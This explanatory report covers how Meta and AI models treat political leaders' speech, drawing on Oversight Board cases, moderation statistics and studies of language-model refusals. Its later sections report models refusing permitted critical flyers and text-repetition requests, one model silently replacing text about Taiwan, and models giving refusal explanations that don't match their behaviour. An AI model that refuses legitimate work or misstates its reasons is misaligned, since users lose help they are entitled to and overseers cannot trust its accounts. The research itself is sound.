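The Oversight Board's *Brazilian general’s speech* (2023) concerned an official's words in another person's post. On 3 January 2023, two days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became Brazil's president, a Facebook user posted a 92-second video about the election. In it, a uniformed general who supported the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, told people to "hit the streets" and go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The user's caption called on people to "besiege" Congress, and text over an image of the burning government district urged them to storm it.

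Four users reported the video seven times in two days. Seven reviewers left it up, one of them on appeal, and none escalated it. On 8 January, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Brazil's Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Oversight Board had shortlisted the case, and accepted that it had been wrong to leave it up. The Board found that the post unambiguously called for people to force their way into government buildings, which Meta's rules prohibited.

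The reports reached people quickly, so the error was human. According to Meta, all seven reviewers spoke fluent Portuguese and had the cultural knowledge to review Brazilian posts. If reviewers made independent mistakes 10% of the time, all seven would be wrong about a violating post only once in ten million cases. They much more likely shared a cause of error, such as the same training or an unclear instruction. Requiring several reviewers to agree can therefore be less reliable than it looks, because they may all make the same mistake.

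An exception based on the poster's account would not have applied to this video, although the general's uniform probably made the call more persuasive. The general's words alone could have described a lawful demonstration, but the user's caption and the burning buildings made the meaning clear. A classifier that transcribed only the speech would have missed the clearest evidence, and one that treated any clip of an official as news might have protected the video. This copy probably had little influence on the riot, since people played it about 18,000 times and nobody shared it, but similar videos were circulating on several platforms.

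### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Meta's process worked much better in a case about a Russian passport. In August 2025 a German news agency posted a picture of a passport that its owner, an activist with Russian and German citizenship, had torn up at a press event. The page with the activist's personal data was visible. Classifiers flagged the post within hours for breaking the privacy rule. Reviewers confirmed the violation but sent the post to experts, who granted a newsworthiness allowance. *Board Calls for Meta Policy Exception Allowing Personal Data Disclosure* summarises the Oversight Board's 2026 decision, in which a majority agreed with Meta and thought that neither the software nor the staff had made a mistake. A minority thought that the risk of fraud and online attacks should have outweighed the value of the post.

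The Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs factors such as political speech and a country's circumstances under its newsworthiness policy. It also recommended letting adults reveal their own personal data as a form of political speech. That exception would cover an activist who posted the torn passport personally, but in this case a news agency shared the data, so the agency would still need a newsworthiness allowance.

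The Oversight Board's *Corruption Claims Involving Politician's Children* concerned a post that Meta was right to leave up. In April 2025, a Facebook user posted a family photograph that included children and accused Elizaldy Salcedo Co, then a Philippine congressman, of corruption. In the caption, the user asked how a jet in the children's names had been paid for and ended with a Tagalog phrase that Meta translated as "We will hunt [you] down" and the Board's language experts read as "We will not leave you alone."

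Two classifiers sent the post for human review, one for possible incitement and the other for possible harm to young people, but Meta's software did not prioritize either report. Staff examined the post, which reached 1.7 million views, only after a contact at the Philippine House of Representatives reported it. They consulted local experts and rightly found no threat, and the Board agreed. Meta also said that politicians sometimes ask it to remove corruption claims that mention their families. Complaints from officials may deserve a quick look when children could be in danger, but the official's view of the post should carry no extra weight.

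According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*, a user posted a faked video of a Scottish councillor in November 2025 as part of an album. In the Oversight Board case, the album's caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without evidence. A second video added apparently AI-generated audio to footage of a man with a Palestinian flag, while a final image seemed to be real. Mixing real and fake material can make the fakes more believable, and it makes reviewing each item separately less useful.

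The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech in September 2026, about ten months after the post appeared. The automated handling of the councillor's report had failed, and the majority considered Meta's later decision to leave the video up also wrong.

Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) describes a much milder fake, an eight-second video that appeared to show Péter Magyar reacting with exaggerated frustration to automated campaign calls. Meta decided that it did not break the misinformation rule and left it up, and the Board selected the case in April 2026. The video insulted no vulnerable group and could pass as satire, although some viewers might have taken it as evidence of Magyar's temper.

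The Board has accepted labels instead of removal for some political fakes. In March 2025, shortly after Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, was sent to the International Criminal Court, a user reshared footage of a Serbian protest with added audio and captions that made it look like a pro-Duterte rally in the Netherlands. Software flagged the video, but no fact-checker rated it. About 100,000 people saw it, and nothing told them the rally was fake. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, the Board agreed that the video could stay up but wanted a "High-Risk" label.

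The Board first ruled on account bans in June 2026, in a decision about permanently disabling accounts that target public figures. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for clear information, a fair appeals process, and coordination between platforms about accounts that credibly threaten violence. The Iranian cartoon case shows why appeals matter. Meta punished the cartoon's author for a threat the author had not made, and software closed the appeal. If the penalty had been permanent and the Board had not taken the case, a critic of the government would have lost the account.

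### Why these cases give no error rate

The Board chooses a small number of cases from those that users appeal or Meta refers. Meta referred the Hun Sen video because it considered the case significant and difficult. Easy decisions that Meta gets right have almost no chance of being chosen. The Board overturned Meta in most of the cases above, but this does not mean that Meta gets most decisions about political posts wrong.

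Some kinds of error are also more likely to become public than others. People whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal, whereas the targets of a threat may never see it or may be afraid to report it. An official who gets a post back after a private review has no reason to publicise the mistake. Facebook disclosed the 20 reversed findings on Trump's accounts only when the Board asked. Nearly all of these cases come from Meta, because X, YouTube and TikTok have no board that publishes decisions in such detail.

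Researchers would need a random sample of decisions, including posts that nobody reported, to calculate an error rate. Even Meta has lacked some of the necessary figures. It could not count the removals caused by the lost Öcalan guidance, and it told the Board that it had no data on how common particular election claims were on its platforms in Brazil. After the Trump ruling, the Board asked for figures on account restrictions by region and country. In late 2025 Meta declared that recommendation complete, pointing to reports that break the figures down for EU member states but do not include Cambodia or Brazil.

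## What platform data show about exceptions, labels and reach

Meta documents very few newsworthiness allowances, but politicians now receive nearly half of them. The totals in this table come from Meta.

| Year to 1 June | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | For everyone else | Scaled allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 19% | 55 | Not published |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 60 | 17 |
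| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 18 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 24 | 6 |

Politicians' share of Meta's allowances rose from 16% in the first two years to 45% in the last two, mostly because Meta granted fewer to everyone else. Allowances for politicians rose from 22 to 34, while those for everyone else fell from 115 to 42. Meta may have turned some recurring exceptions into standing context rules, as the Oversight Board often asks, so that fewer ordinary posts need an allowance. Or fewer ordinary posts may now reach the staff who can grant one. The totals fit both explanations, though the first would be good for ordinary users and the second would be bad.

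Meta published each of these totals in August, but as of 23 September 2026 it had not added a figure for the year to June 2026. That year was the first to fall entirely after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, so a lower figure would not necessarily mean Meta had become stricter with politicians.

### What the allowance count leaves out

Meta does not publish how many requests its staff refused, so its twenty allowances for politicians could reflect a lenient policy or a strict one. If staff considered 25 posts and allowed 20, a politician whose post broke a rule could expect an exception, but if they considered 2,000, exceptions would be rare.

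The count also gives every decision the same weight, whether it is a narrow allowance for a post that 300 people saw or a scaled allowance for a slogan that appears in a million posts. Hun Sen's threatening speech, with about 600,000 views, added one to the total for 2023. Meta does not break the figures down by country, so the 20 allowances for politicians in 2025 could come from 20 countries or from a single election campaign.

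The largest gap in the published numbers is posts that stay up without an allowance. If the software never flags a minister's insult, or a reviewer decides that it breaks no rule, nobody needs to grant an exception. For example, the count would not include the 20 findings against Donald Trump's accounts that Facebook reversed. The published numbers are therefore a minimum, and the true amount of special treatment could be much larger.

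### Wrongful removals

Meta wrongly removes far more content than it allows as an exception. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is about 53 million wrongful removals in three months, compared with 44 allowances in a year. Even if only one in 100,000 of the removed items was an important political post, Meta would have wrongly removed about 530 such posts that quarter.

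Meta first published its global precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was still wrong. Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. This makes the same errors look much smaller because the total includes every post, and most posts are ordinary content, such as holiday photographs, that no classifier would flag.

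A single fault can also change the totals quickly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug caused wrongful removals to more than double for a very brief period in late 2025.

Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the items it has acted on. According to Meta's *Precision*, they judge whether each item violated Meta's policies. By that standard, removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph would probably have counted as correct, so a high precision score can't show that Meta protects newsworthy posts. Meta also publishes no separate precision score for officials, journalists or political speech.

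Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a fall of more than 75% in American enforcement mistakes since the company began trying to reduce them. This figure needs similar caution, because a platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. If it used to take down 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and now takes down 25, five of them wrongly, its mistakes have fallen by 75% but its precision is still 80%. More precise software may well explain part of Meta's improvement, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

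For wrongful retention, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Prevalence for most other kinds of content stayed about the same, but this is only partly reassuring because Meta measures violations against its current rules. After it narrowed its definition of hate speech in 2025, some posts that would previously have counted as violations no longer did.

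### Who was on the cross-check lists

Cross-check, Meta's extra review for prominent accounts, affects officials' posts far more often than allowances do. Facebook started the programme in 2013, but most of what outsiders know about it came out after September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists. Since then, according to Meta, any employee can propose an account but only a designated group can add it. The company lists politicians, officials and government institutions, and tries to treat those within a country equally. If it lists one national ministry, for example, it should list them all. It also lists publishers, celebrities and large advertisers, as well as human rights defenders and dissidents, whose opponents may organise false reports against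 them. In November 2024 Meta still gave the size of the lists as about 660,000, its figure from October 2021.

The Oversight Board concluded in December 2022 that Meta had designed the programme more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta chose accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to sort out a mistake. It had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but the ways for journalists and civil society groups to get onto the lists were less clear. Listings in most categories expired after a year unless staff renewed them, but government and civic listings had no default expiry date.

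Meta told the Board that in cross-check it preferred to leave violating posts up rather than remove innocent ones "due to the perception of censorship". By the earlier comparison of harms, that preference makes sense for a minister's crude attack on a rival but not for a post that gives a false polling place.

### How long listed posts stayed up

Meta's target was for the regional team to finish its review in 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. But the overall average was more than five days, and final decisions took about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One item waited 222 days. Meta ranked cases by the rule a post seemed to break, so potential hate speech came before spam. That order would move the minister's insult up the queue, but even a high-priority post could wait days when the regional team had a backlog.

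In one case of such a delay, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent, a clear violation of Meta's rules. The video stayed online for more than a day and had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram, according to press reports that the Board cited. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews. Neymar was not an official and the video had no public-interest value, so the harm came from the rule that a listed account's post stays up until somebody checks it.

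It is still unclear whether cross-check improved moderation decisions. Reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the initial findings against listed accounts, depending on the period. Meta used this overturn rate to justify the programme, but a reversal could have been either a prevented mistake or an unrecorded exception, as with the reversed findings against Trump. An independent panel could have distinguished the two by judging a sample of the posts without knowing who wrote them. The Board found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check was more accurate than its ordinary quality control.

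The later precision figures make the high overturn rates more puzzling. They suggest that only about one ordinary removal in ten is wrong, yet reviewers reversed at least three in ten findings against listed accounts. The gap may partly reflect differences in the data, since the two figures come from different years and one covers removals while the other covers flags. Classifiers may also do worse on politicians, who quote opponents and argue about wars. But leniency towards important people is an obvious possible explanation, and Meta has not published the data that could rule it out.

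### What Meta changed after the Board's opinion

The Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check. Meta committed to implementing 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five, and said it would study the other one. It agreed to separate public-interest listings from business listings where possible, to use reviewers who know the language and region, and to set time limits for reviews. It also confirmed that it already removed some extremely severe content while a review was pending, and made some other potentially harmful content less visible.

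Delays seem to have fallen sharply. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023), Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts by mid-2023 and cut the time to resolve 90% of cases by 96% compared with the second half of 2022. If the earlier average had still been five days, a 96% cut would bring it to just under five hours. That figure doesn't cover the remaining tenth of cases, which could easily include a minister's post that needs a decision from several teams and an executive.

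Meta declined to publicly mark the accounts of officials and candidates on the lists, arguing that a mark would attract attackers and encourage people to exploit the system. This argument is plausible for a dissident, but a government minister is already an obvious target, and most people would guess that a minister is on the list. Meta also declined to report how many views violating posts gained while they waited for review, the number that would come closest to measuring the harm the programme causes. It agreed to work towards an annual report on cross-check but would not commit to including any particular figures.

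### How quickly posts reach their audience

How much a delay matters depends on how fast people see a post. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examines this using public Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers and influencers around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The researchers found 10,811 posts that had disappeared, then used similar posts to predict how many likes, comments and shares each would have received if it had stayed up.

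In the period before the riot, 90% of all engagement came within 30 hours of posting. Half of the posts that disappeared did so within about 21 hours, but their disappearance prevented only about 21% of the engagement they would otherwise have had, because the rest had already happened.

Facebook did even less to limit the spread of older posts after the riot. It announced new rules against praising the attack and, on 11 January, a ban on the slogan "Stop the Steal". The researchers saw a clear change in removals only on 12 January, when 1,416 older posts began to disappear. By then almost everyone who would react to them had already done so, and the removals prevented less than 1% of future engagement.

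The researchers could not see why a post had disappeared, so publishers may have deleted some of the posts themselves. The researchers also checked each page only once a day and could have missed posts that Facebook removed within hours, which would make its moderation look slower than it was. The sample covers news pages rather than officials' accounts, during one winter on one platform. Still, the gap between 30 hours and the five days that cross-check used to take is wide enough that these limits hardly affect the comparison.

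This means the platform's first-day decision about an exception is the only one that affects most readers. If it leaves the minister's post up while senior staff consider an allowance, nearly everyone who would see the post will have seen it before they decide. If it hides the post and restores it five days later, the public record is intact, but the post misses most of its audience. The Sudanese user got the video back, but only after more than a month, when it was no longer news.

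Companies could reduce this problem by making some decisions in advance. X has done this for false information about where to vote, which is on its published list of rules that it will hardly ever make an exception to. For less urgent posts, Goldstein and colleagues recommend investigating ways to slow the spread of content. A platform could stop recommending any flagged post, whoever wrote it, for a few hours while a reviewer reads it. An innocent speaker would lose some of their audience, but much less than if the post were removed.

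### Labels and blocks on Trump's tweets

*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) examined about 1,150 of Trump's political tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021. Twitter had put a warning label on about 300 of them and blocked users from engaging with 16 more.

Blocking stopped the 16 tweets from spreading on Twitter. This is relevant to X's present notice, which also limits likes and reposts. But people posted the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where they appeared more often and gained more visibility than the messages that Twitter had labelled or left alone. A notice on one platform may therefore do little to limit the spread of a statement that newspapers and other platforms also carry.

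The labelled tweets spread further than the unlabelled ones, but this doesn't show that the labels caused the difference. Twitter labelled tweets that disputed the election result, which Trump's supporters may have been especially keen to share. Suppose an election tweet would get 100,000 retweets without a label and 80,000 with one, while Trump's other tweets average 50,000. The labelled tweets would then spread 60% further than the others, even though the label cut their spread by a fifth. Sanderson and colleagues made the same point about their result.

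In *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022) tried to separate the effect of a label from that of the tweet's content. They found that whether one of Trump's tweets was false affected how much people shared and engaged with it, but that labels had no overall effect. However, labels that shared words or a topic with the tweet did reduce engagement, and stronger rebuttals made the replies less toxic. A specific correction such as "Polling stations in the eastern districts have not moved" may therefore work better than a general statement that the claim is disputed.

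Timing also complicates these comparisons. Twitter reported in November 2020 that about 74% of the people who viewed labelled election tweets, from all users, saw them after it had added the label or warning. About a quarter therefore saw the tweets without one. A tweet may also get a label because it is already spreading quickly, so its popularity may not be an effect of the label.

A platform could settle the matter by labeling a random half of the borderline posts and comparing the two halves. Withholding a label from a post that gives a false polling place would be wrong, even for an experiment, but a platform could reasonably withhold one from a minister's exaggerated crime figures, where it is unsure that a label helps at all. Because the Trump studies measured sharing and replies, they also can't show whether a label changed what readers believed.

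Trump is an unusual politician, so a study of his account alone is weak evidence about officials in general. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) compared the links that members of the German and British parliaments and the US Congress had posted on Twitter. From 2016 onwards, Republicans in Congress increasingly linked to untrustworthy websites, and the gap between them and Democrats widened. In Germany and Britain, the differences between left and right were smaller and stayed about the same.

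The researchers rated websites, not individual claims, so their method would miss the minister's announcement, which contains no link. But their results suggest that in some countries an exemption from fact-checking would benefit one party much more than the other.

### Threats against members of Congress

Officials are also targets of abuse. The best recent figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose head predicted in January 2025 that Meta's policy change would leave more harmful content online. In June 2026 the group published an analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled, harassment more than doubled, and racist and gendered abuse also rose, according to The Star's *Watchdog*. The threats targeted lawmakers of both parties. The group also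 found more comments inciting violence against President Trump, including one that said he "deserves a bullet through his head".

Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not address the findings because it had not received the report before publication. Meta and the report could both be right, because Meta's figure covers everything people view on the platform, and comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of that. Threats and hateful conduct also fall under different rules. Meta did report an increase in bullying and harassment, a closer match to what the report measured, on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. It attributed that increase largely to changes in how it trains reviewers and labels its samples.

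A before-and-after comparison can't establish that Meta's policy change caused the fourfold rise. A new president took office in the same month as the change, and Congress was dealing with different issues in the two periods. But the earlier six months included a presidential election, which probably made comments unusually hostile, so the comparison might understate the rise.

The timing of the data collection could also matter. If the researchers gathered all the comments at once, Meta would have had longer to delete the older threats, and the earlier period would seem to have had fewer threats than it did. The count also doesn't separate two possible effects of the policy. Meta may have left up threats that it would once have removed, or people may have written more of them because they expected no penalty. Either would harm lawmakers, but only the second would mean that users' behaviour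 had changed.

A comparison with the same lawmakers' comments on a platform that had not changed its rules would have helped. If threats had quadrupled there too, national politics would be the more likely cause, whereas level numbers would have made the case against Meta much stronger.

Part of Meta's response supports the group's complaint about enforcement, whatever caused the increase. According to Zeta's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation*, Meta said a day after its first statement that it had removed the comments in the report that broke its rules. These comments broke even the rules Meta had kept, yet some had apparently been online for about a year, and Meta removed them only after an outside group published them.

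## Tests of how assistants handle requests about political leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that several leading AI models will write a protest flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III but usually refuse to write one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. In this controlled test, researchers sent the same requests many times and changed only the place and the leader or institution. Platform data can't isolate the effect of a name in this way. The Board tested criticism of leaders, and no published test appears to make the same comparison for leaders' own false statements.

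### Criticism of leaders in ten jurisdictions

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two prompts asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

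The Board chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The five "permissive" ones, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The prompts for each jurisdiction covered four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Five repetitions of every combination made 14,000 requests. Technical failures left 13,524 usable responses.

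| Request | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap for critical flyers and limericks was statistically significant. After the Board allowed for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval is wide, from about 2.8 to 27, probably because the sample included only ten jurisdictions.

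The average hides very different models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board's text gives for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

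The overall averages imply that the other two, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and over 40% of those about permissive ones. (The Board shortens the Anthropic models' names to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.) GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally but still refused about a quarter of the requests in each.

One table in the Board's report conflicts with these figures, apparently because the Board swapped the Gemini rows with the DeepSeek rows, and the two GPT rows with each other. The table compares each model's refusal rate for Taiwan with its average for the other four permissive jurisdictions, so a weighted average of the two should equal the model's permissive rate. It does for Claude Sonnet: (4 × 7.5 + 47.5) / 5 = 15.5, which rounds to 16%. But the row for Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused according to the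 text, works out to 7%, the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. The Gemini 3 Pro row works out to 4%, the figure for DeepSeek-R1, and the two DeepSeek rows match the Gemini models' figures. The GPT-5 mini row works out to 23%, the figure for GPT-5.2.

Swapping rows doesn't change the averages across all ten models. On average, the models refused about 24% of the critical requests about Taiwan and 11% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan protects free speech well, so its own laws can't explain the difference. The legal explanation also fits Turkey poorly. Turkey punishes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Models may have learned to treat some subjects as sensitive, whether or not local law restricts criticism of them.

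### What counted as a refusal

The Oversight Board counted responses that avoided the task as refusals, such as a flyer that praised the leader or stayed neutral, or a limerick that said nothing bad about its target. On the opinion prompts, it also counted responses that set out both sides without answering yes or no. By that standard, a model that follows a policy of giving balanced answers on politics will refuse often, so the 41% for opinions partly reflects what developers intended.

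Experts labelled 1,090 responses by hand, and the Board used these to develop seven classifiers, one for each prompt. Pairs of reviewers then judged 390 other responses without seeing the classifiers' labels, and the classifiers agreed with them on 380, or 97%. The classifiers wrongly counted five responses as refusals and missed five actual refusals, so the errors roughly cancel out in the totals. Errors this small can't produce a gap of 20 percentage points unless they fall mostly on one group of countries, and the Board found no such pattern.

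The Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services from an Australian internet address and turned off the optional filters. It also gave every model the same one-line instruction to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore describe the underlying models. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) presented them as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot, but Claude.ai adds its own instructions, so its answers may differ.

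### Why the models refused

Models often explained their refusals, but these explanations are not evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers against Erdoğan, and one refusal included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi, its explanation was that it does not produce material criticising world leaders, but it wrote all five against Trump. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not match the process behind the refusal.

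The Board could not determine the cause from the responses alone. In *An Export We Don't Want*, a summary of the study, Board member Nicolas Suzor lists biases in the training data and interactions between safety measures among the possible causes. He thinks inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

Some refusals may come from concern for the user. The flyer prompt mentions a protest in the country but doesn't say that the user is in Australia. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But refusing is a poor way to protect someone who may know the risk better than the model does. The assistant could instead write the flyer and warn the user about the law.

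Safety concerns also affected the opinions. Models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive jurisdictions, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against governments in restrictive ones. The models' written reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of answers against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% for permissive ones. A yes-or-no answer can't distinguish between protesting being dangerous and the protesters having no good cause. DeepSeek-V3 stood out because all 60 of its opinions on China's leaders and institutions favoured them.

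The study suggests that an assistant might be least willing to help people criticise their country's interior minister if criticism is already dangerous there. It can't show whether assistants protect officials more than other people, because every target was an official or a government body. The Board also did not analyse whether models treated a named person differently from an office or an institution. Comparing the results with requests for flyers against business owners or newspaper editors in the same countries would show how much of the caution is due to the target holding public office.

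Newer models have replaced several of those the Board tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, and Anthropic reported that month that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Finding out whether the gap between leaders has closed would require running the Board's prompts again on the newer models.

### Refusals to repeat text about politicians

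Repeating text is a simpler request than writing a protest flyer because the model doesn't have to compose an argument. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tests this request with a system called AI Watchman, which sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by a Wikipedia article. The system covers 3,121 articles on 421 social issues and reruns the test every two weeks.

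In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests, DeepSeek about 2.6% and GPT-5 1.2%. GPT-4.1's refusals centred on articles about American political figures, most often Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This looks like special caution about politicians, but length may explain part of it. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, and articles about presidents tend to be long. Length can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones.

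AI Watchman also sends the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter for harmful content. The filter flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter.

GPT-5 refused to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and offered a summary without the demeaning language. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule on transformation requests, the model should have repeated the text. If it handled the minister's post the same way, a reader would learn that the minister had insulted the minority but not that the insult was "parasites".

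Silent changes are worse because the user may not notice them. In April 2025, when Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves such substitutions out of its refusal rates, although the Board's broader definition would have counted them. The rates therefore understate how often models fail to repeat the text they are given.

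The researchers also found that a single attempt can mislead. GPT-4.1 had repeated the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, but when they sent the same request 100 more times, it refused 75 times. The Board's five repetitions are better than one but still give only a rough picture of how a model handles requests about any individual leader. If a model refuses a request 75% of the time, about one in ten sets of five attempts will contain two refusals or fewer.

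Refusal rates can also change within weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. GPT-5 showed no such increase. A test of how an assistant handles a politician soon goes out of date, whether a new policy or chance caused the change.

### Companies' own tests of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains requests for help written from two opposing political perspectives. In one pair, the first prompt is about the Democrats' approach to healthcare and the second is about the Republicans'. A model loses points if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

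Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 5% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

The Board tested the same two Claude models four months later and found far more refusals. Opus 4.1 refused about 55% of the Board's requests for critical material even when they concerned permissive jurisdictions, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. The two studies are compatible because their tests differed. Anthropic mostly tested American politics, and a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike while treating American and Chinese leaders very differently. Sonnet 4.5 wrote every flyer against Trump that the Board requested. Anthropic also included the system instructions from Claude.ai, which the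 Board did not use.

The choice of grader also affects the results. When Anthropic reran part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do the task. If assistants were asked to translate the minister's post, a grader with this weakness might accept a polite paragraph about the importance of elections instead.

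For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It then used GPT-5 thinking to score the answers for five kinds of bias, including refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI found that such refusals were rare and that GPT-5's overall bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the company's earlier models.

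In OpenAI's test, one of the more common problems was a model presenting a political view as its own instead of attributing it to a source. Stating a minister's claim as fact in a summary would be a similar mistake, but the test may not cover it because OpenAI tested political opinions and excluded answers that rely on web search.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the political ones. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of the political responses showed signs of bias.

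Anthropic's election tests are closer to the request for a more persuasive version of the minister's post. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests using 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence campaigns, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Anthropic does not report whether any of the requests involved a false statement by a serving official, which a model might treat as legitimate government information.

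### Summaries, quotations and fact-checks

Assistants usually summarise news faithfully. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles by the AI tools in three web browsers. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%.

These figures measure whether a summary matches its source, not whether its claims are true. A tool summarising the minister's own post could repeat the false polling place and still get a perfect score. The results also don't show how often a summary of a news report drops the words "the minister says", because the study did not separate officials' claims from the rest.

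An assistant may not recognise an official's words without a name attached. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even the strongest of 11 models often failed to identify the author of a quotation. Most models were more accurate with White authors, particularly men. If a user pastes in two sentences from a little-known minister, the assistant will probably apply any special treatment only if the user says who wrote them.

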